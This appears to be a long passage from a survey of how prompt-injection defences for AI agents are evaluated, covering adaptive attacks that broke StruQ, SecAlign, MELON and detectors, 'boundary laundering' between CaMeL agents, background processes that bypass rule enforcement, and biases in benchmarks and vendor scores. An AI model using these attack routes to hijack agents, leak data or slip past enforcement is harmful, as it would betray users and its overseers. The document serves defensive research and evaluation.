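A defence can also fail without a new attack if the original test was too narrow. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) re-tested two training-based defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on text tasks such as spam detection and multiple-choice questions. The original evaluations had mostly used one planted instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. For attacks optimised with gradients, those evaluations had reported attack success scores of 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign, on a scale from 0 to 1.

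| | Original report | Existing attack, wider range of tasks | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

The paired figures are for two sets of tasks, with only 50 and 25 cases. Most of StruQ's increase came before Jia and colleagues adapted the attack, which suggests that the main problem with its original test was the narrow choice of planted instructions.

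The researchers also found that a detector can score well on AUC, a common measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless text, and still use the wrong threshold for flagging text. An early version of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on one set of tasks but flagged 89% of the harmless texts. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect AUC on the other set but missed 69% of the attacks there, and 100% once the researchers adapted them.

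Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, gave the attacker copies of the model saved at different stages of its defensive training, which normally only the developer would have. With these copies, attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. The improvement came from access to the copies rather than from extra computation, because a standard optimised attack did only slightly better against the defended models when it was allowed the same number of steps.

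No outsider would have those copies, so the audit alone can't show what a real attacker could do. When the researchers used only the original and defended models, which anyone can download, they still succeeded in 90% of 20 cases. One attack text they developed on a SecAlign model also worked 63.9% of the time on a different model, Meta SecAlign 8B. Texts developed on two less similar models never worked on it. The weakness was therefore real, but the main tests only required the attack to make the model print a fixed phrase, which is much easier than making an agent carry out a task.

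Defences built for agents did much better in a re-test from November 2025. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran nine of them on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent. Most had an ASR below 10% against the benchmarks' static attacks. The researchers then studied the failures and designed attacks on particular weaknesses. On AgentDojo, these raised the ASR to between two and nearly five times its earlier level, but it stayed below 6% for all six defences they attacked on a large scale. It rose from 0.95% to 4.53% for MELON and from 0.95% to 1.90% for CaMeL.

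The CaMeL result amounts to about nine more successes in 949 cases. It may be partly due to a change in scoring, because Ji and colleagues used a language model instead of AgentDojo's own programs to judge the new attacks.

The MELON result is more informative because Nasr and colleagues attacked the same defence on the same benchmark and succeeded in 71% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. The two tests used different models and cases, but the biggest difference is probably the attack. Ji and colleagues wrote a template by hand and barely refined it, while Nasr and colleagues used a search that could try hundreds of texts for each case and use the results to improve later attempts. Both attacks were adaptive, so calling an attack adaptive doesn't show that the test was demanding.

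### Rules enforced outside the model

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model to recognise or ignore an attack. Other defences use an ordinary program to decide which actions the agent may take. In the vendor case, a rule could allow emails only to the finance manager. The agent might still follow the planted comment and try to email the attacker, but the program would block the email.

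Progent works roughly by checking every tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. CaMeL plans from the user's request alone and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), which proposes a related defence, argues that even an attacker who knows the rules can only steer the agent towards actions the rules allow. This holds only if the rules are sound. When a language model chose the rules, the paper's own adaptive attack succeeded in about 10% of AgentDojo's Banking scenarios and in none from the other suites.

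Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or other defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not succeed in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the plan must depend on what the agent reads.

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and two colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent with an adaptive attack in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. Their attack was a single template aimed at the one part of Progent that a language model controls, the writing and updating of the rules. The table gives the ASR, averaged over three runs.

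| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but it reduced utility under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording they used to mislead the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. They call the result one small data point and disclose that their company builds security tools on this kind of defence. The three runs gave very similar results, but all used the same cases and template.

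This is one of at least two published adaptive tests of policy-based monitors, although *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) described it as "the only published" one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran adaptive attacks on ten defences, four of which, including Progent and CaMeL, restrict what the agent may do. A language model revised each attack over six rounds, with only the attack's success rate as feedback.

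With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the new attack had an ASR of 28.0% against PIGuard, compared with 0% for the static attack. Against DRIFT, which combines restrictions with a model that checks for suspicious instructions, the ASR rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. Against Progent, the new attack's ASR was 7.7%, no higher than the static attack's. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced benign utility the most for four of the five models.

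Detectors and rules differed most clearly when users let something the agent would read determine its actions, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. On such tasks, the ASR against PIGuard was 54.2%, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Against Progent, it never exceeded 11% on either kind of task. Ma and colleagues point out that on these open-ended tasks Progent often allows only tools that read data, which protects the user but presumably leaves much of the list undone.

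*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that act by running shell commands. Across five models, neither adaptation clearly reduced the ASR compared with an undefended agent. One possible reason is that a single shell tool can do almost anything, so rules that only check which tool is used achieve little. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, which are simpler than the full systems.

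A rule also can't stop an action that never reaches the program enforcing it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect, such as starting a background process that keeps running after the tool call has ended. They found that five of these bypass every kind of control they studied except one in the operating system's kernel. AgentDojo can't reveal this weakness, because its agents act only through the tools it gives them.

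### Three objections to adaptive tests

Ji and colleagues argue that ready-made templates are the most realistic test because real attackers usually have little computing power and don't know what system they are attacking. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They say a defence that can be broken with a day of ordinary computing shouldn't count as secure.

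The objection has some merit against the audit by Yang and colleagues, which began with access that no outsider has. It is weaker against the search. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The attacks in *AutoDojo* took only six rounds of revision, though each round covered several user tasks. A company with little worth stealing could reasonably accept a defence that only makes attacks take more effort, but it then needs to know how much effort is enough to break the defence.

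Another objection is that adaptive results are hard to rank. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare defences, because they didn't use the same attacks and tests for all 12. Even with one method and one set of cases, the order can change with the model. Spotlighting had the highest search ASR of the seven defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lowest on GPT-5 Mini. Results also depend on the attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a search-based attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against the small model Qwen3-4B, and a gradient-based attack 24.1%. Static tests are easier to compare and can still expose defences that fail against known attacks.

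The hardest problem is interpreting a failed attack, which may only show that the attacker wasn't good enough. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, for example, attacks developed on small open-weight models didn't transfer to GPT-5, but a search aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time.

An attack's failure against a defence is more informative if the same attack works elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues never ran their adaptive template against an undefended agent, so its low success rate could be due to Progent or to the template. The attack method in *AutoDojo* succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o mini with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, which is much better evidence that Progent helped. It still doesn't show that a stronger attacker would fail. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke 13 defences for image-recognition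 systems, all of which had already been through adaptive tests.

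## Benchmarks built by the authors of a defence

The people who propose a defence usually run its first tests, and many of them also build the benchmark, often because existing ones don't cover what they study. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, study agents that help run computer networks, where the planted text may be in a support ticket and the harm may be an unapproved change to a firewall. None of AgentDojo's suites resembles this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, needed a test in which planted text passes from one agent to another, but AgentDojo has only one agent.

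A new benchmark may also be better than the old ones, since the people who build it have thought hard about the problem. But they choose the attacks, ordinary tasks, rival defences and success checks, and decide when to stop revising, so even honest researchers can end up with a test that suits their own defence.

Some benchmarks are more independent than others of the defences they test. Edoardo Debenedetti led the work on both AgentDojo and the defence CaMeL, but AgentDojo came out months before CaMeL, and many other groups have used it, found faults in it and compared their own defences on it. A benchmark that appears in the same paper as the defence has had none of this scrutiny.

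### Ways a test can favour the defence

The most direct problem arises when a test contains only the attacks its designers built the defence to stop. In NetInjectBench, an agent reads a document and proposes one tool call. In 80 of the 130 scenarios, the document contains a planted instruction, such as a false claim that a manager has approved a configuration change. The defence is a program that allows the change only if a separate approval record confirms the tool, the device, the exact change and the time. The benchmark supplies this record and excludes tampering with the record from its threat model. With the defence in place, none of the 240 attacks across three small models succeeded, compared with 82.5% when the agent's chosen action ran unchecked.

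Under those rules the program could hardly fail, because the attacker can only write claims about approval and the program never reads them. The result confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show what happens when records are out of date or an attacker can edit them, as Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge. The zero therefore reflects the assumption about the record as much as the quality of the defence. The design still seems sensible, since real companies do keep such records.

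The measure of success can have the same problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, propose a defence for chatbots that gives attackers harmless but misleading answers to waste their time. Their benchmark, EMRA, includes a "deceptive rate", the share of dialogues in which the system misleads the attacker. Their defence averages 34%, while the five rivals score between 0.2% and 6.8%, depending on the model. The rivals are designed to refuse harmful requests, not to mislead attackers, so a low score does not mean they failed.

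EMRA also uses one company's models in several roles. GPT-4 rephrased the harmful questions and judged the answers, and GPT-5 ran the defence. If these models share blind spots, the test may lack attacks that GPT-4 wouldn't generate, and the judge may miss harmful answers that the defence also missed. There is no evidence that this happened. GPT-4 seems to have written only 100 of the 5,200 test prompts, and most of the others combine 50 existing jailbreak templates with 100 harmful questions from a public collection.

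Comparing a defence with weak rivals can make a modest gain look large. Li and colleagues report that their defence cuts the ASR by 69% on average relative to the five rivals. The best rival, GoalPriority, had an average ASR of 4.3% across three models. The new defence had 3.2%, about a quarter lower. The test may have helped GoalPriority, because the jailbreak templates apparently came from GoalPriority's public code.

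Researchers can also fit a defence to a test unintentionally, by revising the defence until its score looks good. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 50 attacks, and every version would let through 10% of attacks in the long run. If their results vary independently, the version with the best score will let through only one or two of the 50 on average, or about 3%. On 50 new attacks it would let through about five, because its better score was due to chance.

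Easy benign tasks hide how much a defence interferes with legitimate work. NetInjectBench avoids this problem by including ten scenarios in which the approval record does confirm a configuration change, so the agent should make it. A blanket ban on configuration changes had an ASR of only 5.0% and might have looked like a reasonable defence without these scenarios, but it blocked every legitimate change in them.

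Researchers could expose most of these problems by also testing the defence on a benchmark that someone else built, as long as that benchmark tests the property they claim the defence has.

### MultiAgentDojo and multi-CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single agent with two models. The first turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, and never sees untrusted text. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a team of agents is safe if each one runs CaMeL.

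Each agent treats the message from its coordinator as a request from its user. In the two-agent vendor case, a coordinator might put the checklist summary into its message to the mailbox agent, which would then write its plan from text that includes the outsider's comment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their new defence, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and a program blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

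To test the defence, they turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They kept AgentDojo's 949 cases, divided its tools among specialist agents by function, and added a coordinator that receives the user's request and delegates the work.

| Suite | Specialist agents, with their number of tools |
|---|---|
| Workspace | Email (9), calendar (7), files (8) |
| Banking | Transactions (7), files (1), account details (3) |
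| Slack | Messages and channels (9), web pages (2) |
| Travel | Hotels (5), restaurants (9), car rental (7), an assistant for flights, calendar and email (7) |

Reusing AgentDojo limits the researchers' freedom, because other people wrote the tasks and the attacker's goals. But the researchers still chose how to divide the tools among the agents. A different division would change how often text passes between agents, and therefore how many attacks could succeed. They did check that the new structure hadn't made the tasks harder. With no attack and no defence, five models completed an average of 71.0% of tasks in AgentDojo and 71.7% in MultiAgentDojo.

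The table gives the average ASR over the five models. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Protection | Average ASR | Successes in 4,745 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | About 610 |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | About 9 |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0 |

CaMeL in each agent had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so multi-CaMeL could prevent only about nine more. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that all of these involved boundary laundering, which is good evidence that multi-CaMeL works as intended. But the nine may not be independent, since a few user tasks that pass web text to another agent could account for all of them. It is also hard to judge from an improvement of 0.2 percentage points how much multi-CaMeL would help against a determined attacker.

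Few of the attacks got through, partly because nobody had designed them to cross from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues did design such an attack in a separate demonstration with three agents. An instruction in a database caused the notification agent to email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents ran CaMeL. This proves the weakness is real, but one demonstration can't show how common it is. An attack adapted to multi-CaMeL would be a harder test than any of the 949 cases.

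The formal argument supports the defence better than the scores do. Part of it is a proof about teams in which every agent runs CaMeL separately. If such a team has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, then for some user request, that data can change what an agent plans to do. The proof assumes that agents can use any of their tools on request and pass on the results. It does not show that users often make requests that are vulnerable in this way.

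The other part concerns multi-CaMeL, in which the coordinator's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The coordinator's messages to other agents can't contain anything that came from a tool, so their plans also depend only on trusted text. Applying the same reasoning to each agent shows that planted text can't add an action to the team's plan. This result includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a benchmark can't test.

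However, the guarantee still allows planted text to affect which of several planned steps the agents take. The argument also covers only teams in which each agent takes orders from one other agent, and it assumes the software keeps instructions and data apart. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the software can miss some indirect links between the two, so an attack might succeed in practice even though the argument is valid.

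The paper also uses an outside benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinator and four specialists handle the maintenance of industrial equipment. It contains no attacks, so it measures only how much the defence interferes with ordinary tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. The main results leave out 29 of the 141 tasks because they were impossible to complete as written, for example because the database lacked the requested dates. This exclusion is reasonable, and the paper also reports results for all the tasks.

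AssetOpsBench therefore supports the claim that multi-CaMeL adds little overhead compared with CaMeL. The claim that it is more secure still depends on the formal argument, the researchers' demonstration and about nine cases in their own benchmark.

### A firewall that its designers attacked

Bhagwatkar and colleagues audited AgentDojo in a paper that also proposes a defence. The main part of the defence, the Sanitizer, is a language model that reads each tool result along with the user's request. It rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the agent sees only the new version.

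With the Sanitizer, GPT-4o had an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo, and its benign utility fell from 83% to 74%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe "perfect security" on four public benchmarks in their abstract, but the ASR was 0.3% on InjecAgent's basic attacks and 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. They say the 16.3% arose because some of the attacker's tools do nothing harmful, so the Sanitizer has no reason to remove them.

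Besides running the public benchmarks, the researchers attacked the Sanitizer and a rival defence called PromptArmor in three stages. They used AgentDojo's Slack suite and moved to the next stage only when the previous one had failed. The table shows how many more cases each stage broke.

| Stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's existing attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven new templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
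| A model that revises the attack up to ten times | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues already had a score of zero on the field's best-known benchmark, and they deserve credit for then publishing evidence from this test that an attacker could succeed in 30% of cases. The static score had greatly understated the risk, as it had for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

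The ranking is less convincing. The Sanitizer leads by 45.5 points, but the seven templates alone contributed 51.5 points in its favour. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote those templates knowing how both defences work, and PromptArmor's designers might have written seven others that reversed the result.

But PromptArmor did better in the adaptive stage, which depends less on the researchers' own ideas. The first two stages left 87.5% of cases unbroken for the Sanitizer and 28% for PromptArmor. The revising model then broke 20% of the Sanitizer's remaining cases and 12.5% of PromptArmor's. These figures can't rank the defences either, because the earlier stages had broken far more of PromptArmor's cases, and those left were probably the hardest to break. A fairer comparison would run the adaptive attack against each defence from the start, with the same number of attempts.

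The comparison on AgentDojo has another weakness. Bhagwatkar and colleagues state that they couldn't fully reproduce the results for PromptArmor, CaMeL and MELON, so they copied the published figures. Differences in settings could therefore explain some of the gaps between defences. They also object that PromptArmor uses different instructions for different benchmarks, whereas the Sanitizer always uses the same ones. Using the same instructions limits tuning to any one benchmark, but researchers can still revise them after seeing the results from all their tests.

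### Guard systems on other people's data

A guard is a separate model or program that checks what an agent reads or does. Several papers that propose a guard also introduce their own test sets. GuardAgent (2024) introduced one for access to hospital records and another for web browsing. ShieldAgent (2025) introduced its own test set, but tested its guard on three existing ones as well.

A guard's results can be very different in later tests on outside data. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on InjecAgent*, a page that collects scores from papers, lists these results from April 2026.

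| Defence | ASR, basic attacks | ASR, reinforced attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 19% | 7% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 13% | 2% |
| AgentWatcher | 4% | 1% |

PromptArmor reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.47% on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent's basic attacks, the defence stopped only about a fifth of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The two benchmarks differ too much to compare directly, but the low ASR on AgentDojo doesn't hold for every set of attacks. PromptArmor, PIGuard and PromptGuard all did much better against the reinforced attacks, which add a stock phrase, than against the basic ones. They may have learned to detect the phrase rather than the planted request.

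A tester can be biased even when the test set comes from someone else. AgentWatcher was new in April 2026 and has the lowest rates in that month's results, so the figures for competing defences probably come from the paper that proposed it. AgentWatcher's designers had no reason to spend much time getting the best results from PromptArmor, one of those competitors.

Meta tested its guard system, LlamaFirewall, on AgentDojo's tasks. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.6% for the agent without the guard. Because the tasks are public, others can run them to check that baseline.

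### When the designers want the attack to succeed

Researchers who propose an attack have the opposite incentive, since a high ASR makes their discovery look more important. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on teams of agents in which someone has tampered with several tools. The altered tools do no harm separately, and the attack takes effect only when the agents use them in the same job.

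Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 100 tasks of their own and on 100 sets of database tasks adapted from an existing benchmark. The attack success rate was 95% to 100% on their own tasks and 98% to 100% on the adapted ones. But ordinary requests didn't trigger the attack, so they added a step to each request that tells the agent holding sensitive data to use an altered tool.

The attacker therefore controls some of the tools, writes the user's request and can read the agents' memories afterwards. An ASR of 95% under these conditions mainly shows that agents follow a normal-looking instruction to use a tool, not that 95% of teams with altered tools would leak data during ordinary work. The rate would presumably have been close to zero on the original requests.

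The self-built tasks probably did not cause the high rate, since the adapted benchmark gave nearly the same result. GPT-4.1 wrote the new tasks and was also one of the five models tested, but it had no clear advantage on them. Without an attack, it completed 96% of the tasks, and Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 97%. The conditions that Zhu and colleagues built into both tests make the danger look larger. Using an outside benchmark does little to prevent this if the researchers rewrite its requests to suit the attack.

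### Companies that test their own models

AI companies publish security scores for their own models, often from tests that nobody else can run. One example is OpenAI's safety document *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026). According to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections and Luna resisted 95.80%.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and found that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to them. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it means that a test based on GPT-Red partly measures how well GPT-5.6 has learned to resist the attacker used in its training.

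GPT-Red is a strong attacker. IT Brief UK reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared with 13% for human participants. But a model that resists GPT-Red may still be vulnerable to an attacker that uses different methods.

Readers can check this in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports both the company's own test and one by Gray Swan. The table shows the company's resistance scores as attack success rates.

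| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect injections, average per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | About threefold |

Astra improved on both tests, but far more on the one that uses OpenAI's own attacker. The comparison is rough because the two rows count different things. Even so, allowing 15 attempts can't explain Astra's higher rate on Gray Swan's test. If each attempt succeeded 0.21% of the time on average, 15 attempts would produce a success in at most about 3.2% of scenarios (15 × 0.21%), well below 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have worked better on Astra than OpenAI's did, even though Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards switched on. (Schneier's figure of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol is lower than the one here, perhaps because the set of attacks had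 changed.)

A company's own scores can still show a lack of progress. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The October score for GPT-6 Luna implies a rate of 4.20%. If the test was the same, the newer model is slightly easier to hijack.

Companies also decide whether to publish a score. VentureBeat found that Google's launch material for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. If companies tend to leave out bad results, the published scores will overstate how secure the industry's models are.

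Security vendors have a different interest, because alarming results can help them sell protection. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor (which shares its name with the defence discussed above), tests 22 models on office tasks from GDPval, a public set of professional work. The company added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The ASR ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

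PromptArmor advertises high attack success rates (ASR) as a strength of its benchmark, which it says "has leading ASR on frontier models from every provider". An attack that works is more useful for finding weaknesses than one that every model resists. But if designers keep attacks because they work, the average ASR depends on that selection as well as on the models' security. The average of 34.9% across the first 21 models is therefore a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. The differences between models are probably more informative, since all the models faced the same tasks and the company has no obvious reason to favour any one developer.

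The test also seems to be small. All 22 percentages fit 210 runs per model, which would be 42 test cases run five times each. In that case, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% represents five successful attacks, which could all have come from the same test case. PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for this score, which would be too narrow if the calculation treats repeated runs of one case as independent.

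Another security company, Alice, has its own benchmark, which shares two models with FrontierBreach. Alice found a lower failure rate for GPT-5.6 (38%) than for Kimi K3 (44%), while PromptArmor found a slightly higher one for GPT-5.6 Sol (33.3%) than for Kimi K3 (31.4%). PromptArmor's gap is well within its margin of error, so the results don't clearly conflict, but they don't confirm each other. Alice's report also needs checking, because Claude Opus 4.8 improves to a failure rate of 0.17 in the text but has a rate of 0.24 in the table.

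### Safeguards

No single precaution deals with all these biases. The table matches seven safeguards with the problem that each one limits most directly.

| Safeguard | Bias it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An outside benchmark | Tasks and checks that suit the defence | It may not test the property in question |
| Cases written by other people | Attacks drawn only from the designers' own list | The writers may share the designers' assumptions |
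| A frozen held-out set | Tuning on the test | Repeated use turns it into a practice set |
| Hard benign tasks | Defences that score well by blocking useful work | The tasks may be unlike the users' real work |
| An adaptive attack | Static attacks that the defence already stops | The attacker may be weak or have too few attempts |
| Released traces, the full records of each run | Lenient judges and faulty checks | Readers can't see runs that the researchers left out |
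| Independent repetition | Weak versions of rival defences, and lucky results | The new tester may also have a product or defence to promote |

In the vendor case, a team with a new defence could ask colleagues who haven't seen it to write both the attacks and the ordinary tasks. One ordinary task should look suspicious but be legitimate, such as a request to send the vendors' bank details to the company's auditor. The team would get a few examples to work with, and the colleagues would hold back the rest until the defence was finished. If the team changed the defence after seeing the final score, it would need new attacks and tasks.

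Bazinska and colleagues combined two of these safeguards in b3 by taking its attacks from game players and keeping the strongest ones private. OpenAI keeps some attackers, as well as some attacks, out of training. In its static jailbreak tests for Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. This tests whether resistance extends to an attacker not used in training, although OpenAI chose both attackers.

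When designers use models to build a test, they should use different models, preferably from different developers, to write the attacks, run the defence and judge the results. People should then check a sample of the judgements. To make comparisons with rival defences fairer, researchers can give every defence the same attack budget and invite the people who built each rival to choose its settings.

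Independent repetition is the hardest safeguard to obtain because another team has to do the work. Researchers can make it easier by publishing everything that team would need. Peters-Gill and colleagues released MultiAgentDojo along with their versions of both defences and the test scripts. Another group could therefore write attacks aimed at the messages between agents and run the adaptive test that multi-CaMeL still lacks.

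## What an attack success rate can mean, and when two can be compared

Two studies can report the same attack success rate (ASR) and still measure different things. Shahriar and colleagues found two studies that, by coincidence, both report an average ASR of 84.30%. In Agent Security Bench, this is the average for mixed attacks. The other study tests AI2, a method of hijacking an agent's actions, in three kinds of application.

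### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory, which social scientists developed for quantities they can't observe directly, to work out when attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which includes how often attackers pursue each goal.

Two ASRs are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). As a medical example of incoherence, Chouldechova and colleagues compare the two-year survival rate on a new treatment with the three-year survival rate on an old one. A higher rate for the new treatment wouldn't be a reason to prefer it, however large the trial.

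Comparisons of attacks often go wrong in this way when one attack gets more attempts than the other. A 2023 study reported ASRs of 89% for a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older method, GCG, against the same model. For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG collected only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Generation Exploitation may be the better method, but we can't tell from these figures.

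An elaborate attack should therefore have to do better than repeating the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with its output randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each, the best reached 88% against this model and many stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. For agents, the equivalent baseline is a static attack that gets as many attempts as the adaptive attack.

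Two systems can also have the same success rate on one attempt but different rates after many. With Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across most randomness settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness, because the number of requests with almost no chance of succeeding fell. The single-attempt rate is relevant when an attacker can send only one email, and the 49-attempt rate when the attacker can keep trying.

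An attack success rate also depends on the attacker's goals. AgentDojo's attacks on GPT-4o succeeded most often in the Slack suite, but this doesn't show that agents are less secure with messages than with travel bookings, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the goals across suites. Some goals may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had counted as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear breach, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable to answer.

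Their approach is hard to apply in full because nobody knows how often real attackers pursue each goal. But testers can state the mix of goals they assumed, so that readers can disagree with it. The conditions matter only for comparisons, because a single confirmed leak proves that a weakness exists, however the tester chose the attacks.

### When a judge makes different errors on different systems

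Measurement validity can fail even when two tests use the same attacks and the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a formula for the ASR that a tester should expect from one attempt per case:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true probability of success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge records as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it records as successes.

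In their example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each system. Yet the expected ASRs, as scored by the judge, are 46% and 60%. The table gives the breakdown per 100 attempts, calculated from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge records | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks that the judge records as successes | 8 | 15 |
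| Correct judgements | 80 | 80 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much easier to attack, though the two are equally vulnerable. More trials would only make the false difference look more certain. The judge's overall accuracy can't reveal the problem either, so a tester needs its error rates for each system separately. With those rates, the tester can rearrange the formula to recover the true probability:

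α = (recorded ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%, and the result for system B is also 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, and to estimate them people have to label a sample of runs from each system.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of rules as the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

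Their examples come from chatbots, but the formula applies equally to a program that checks an agent's actions. In Shaw's audit, the faulty check wrongly counted 53 of 258 attack runs as successes, a false positive rate of about 21%. Only about three attacks had really succeeded, so nearly all the recorded successes were mistakes.

### Why a rate can be low

Even an accurate ASR doesn't show why attacks succeeded or failed. The five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested on MultiAgentDojo had very different ASRs without any added defence.

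| Model | Benign utility | ASR | 95% interval for the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 21.9% to 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 33.1% to 39.3% |

By ASR alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is far more secure than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Flash Lite fails at most ordinary tasks, and probably at many of the attacker's tasks too. For an attack to succeed, the agent has to reach the planted text, follow it, and carry out what it asks:

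ASR = share of runs that reach the text × share of those that follow it × share of those that finish the attacker's task

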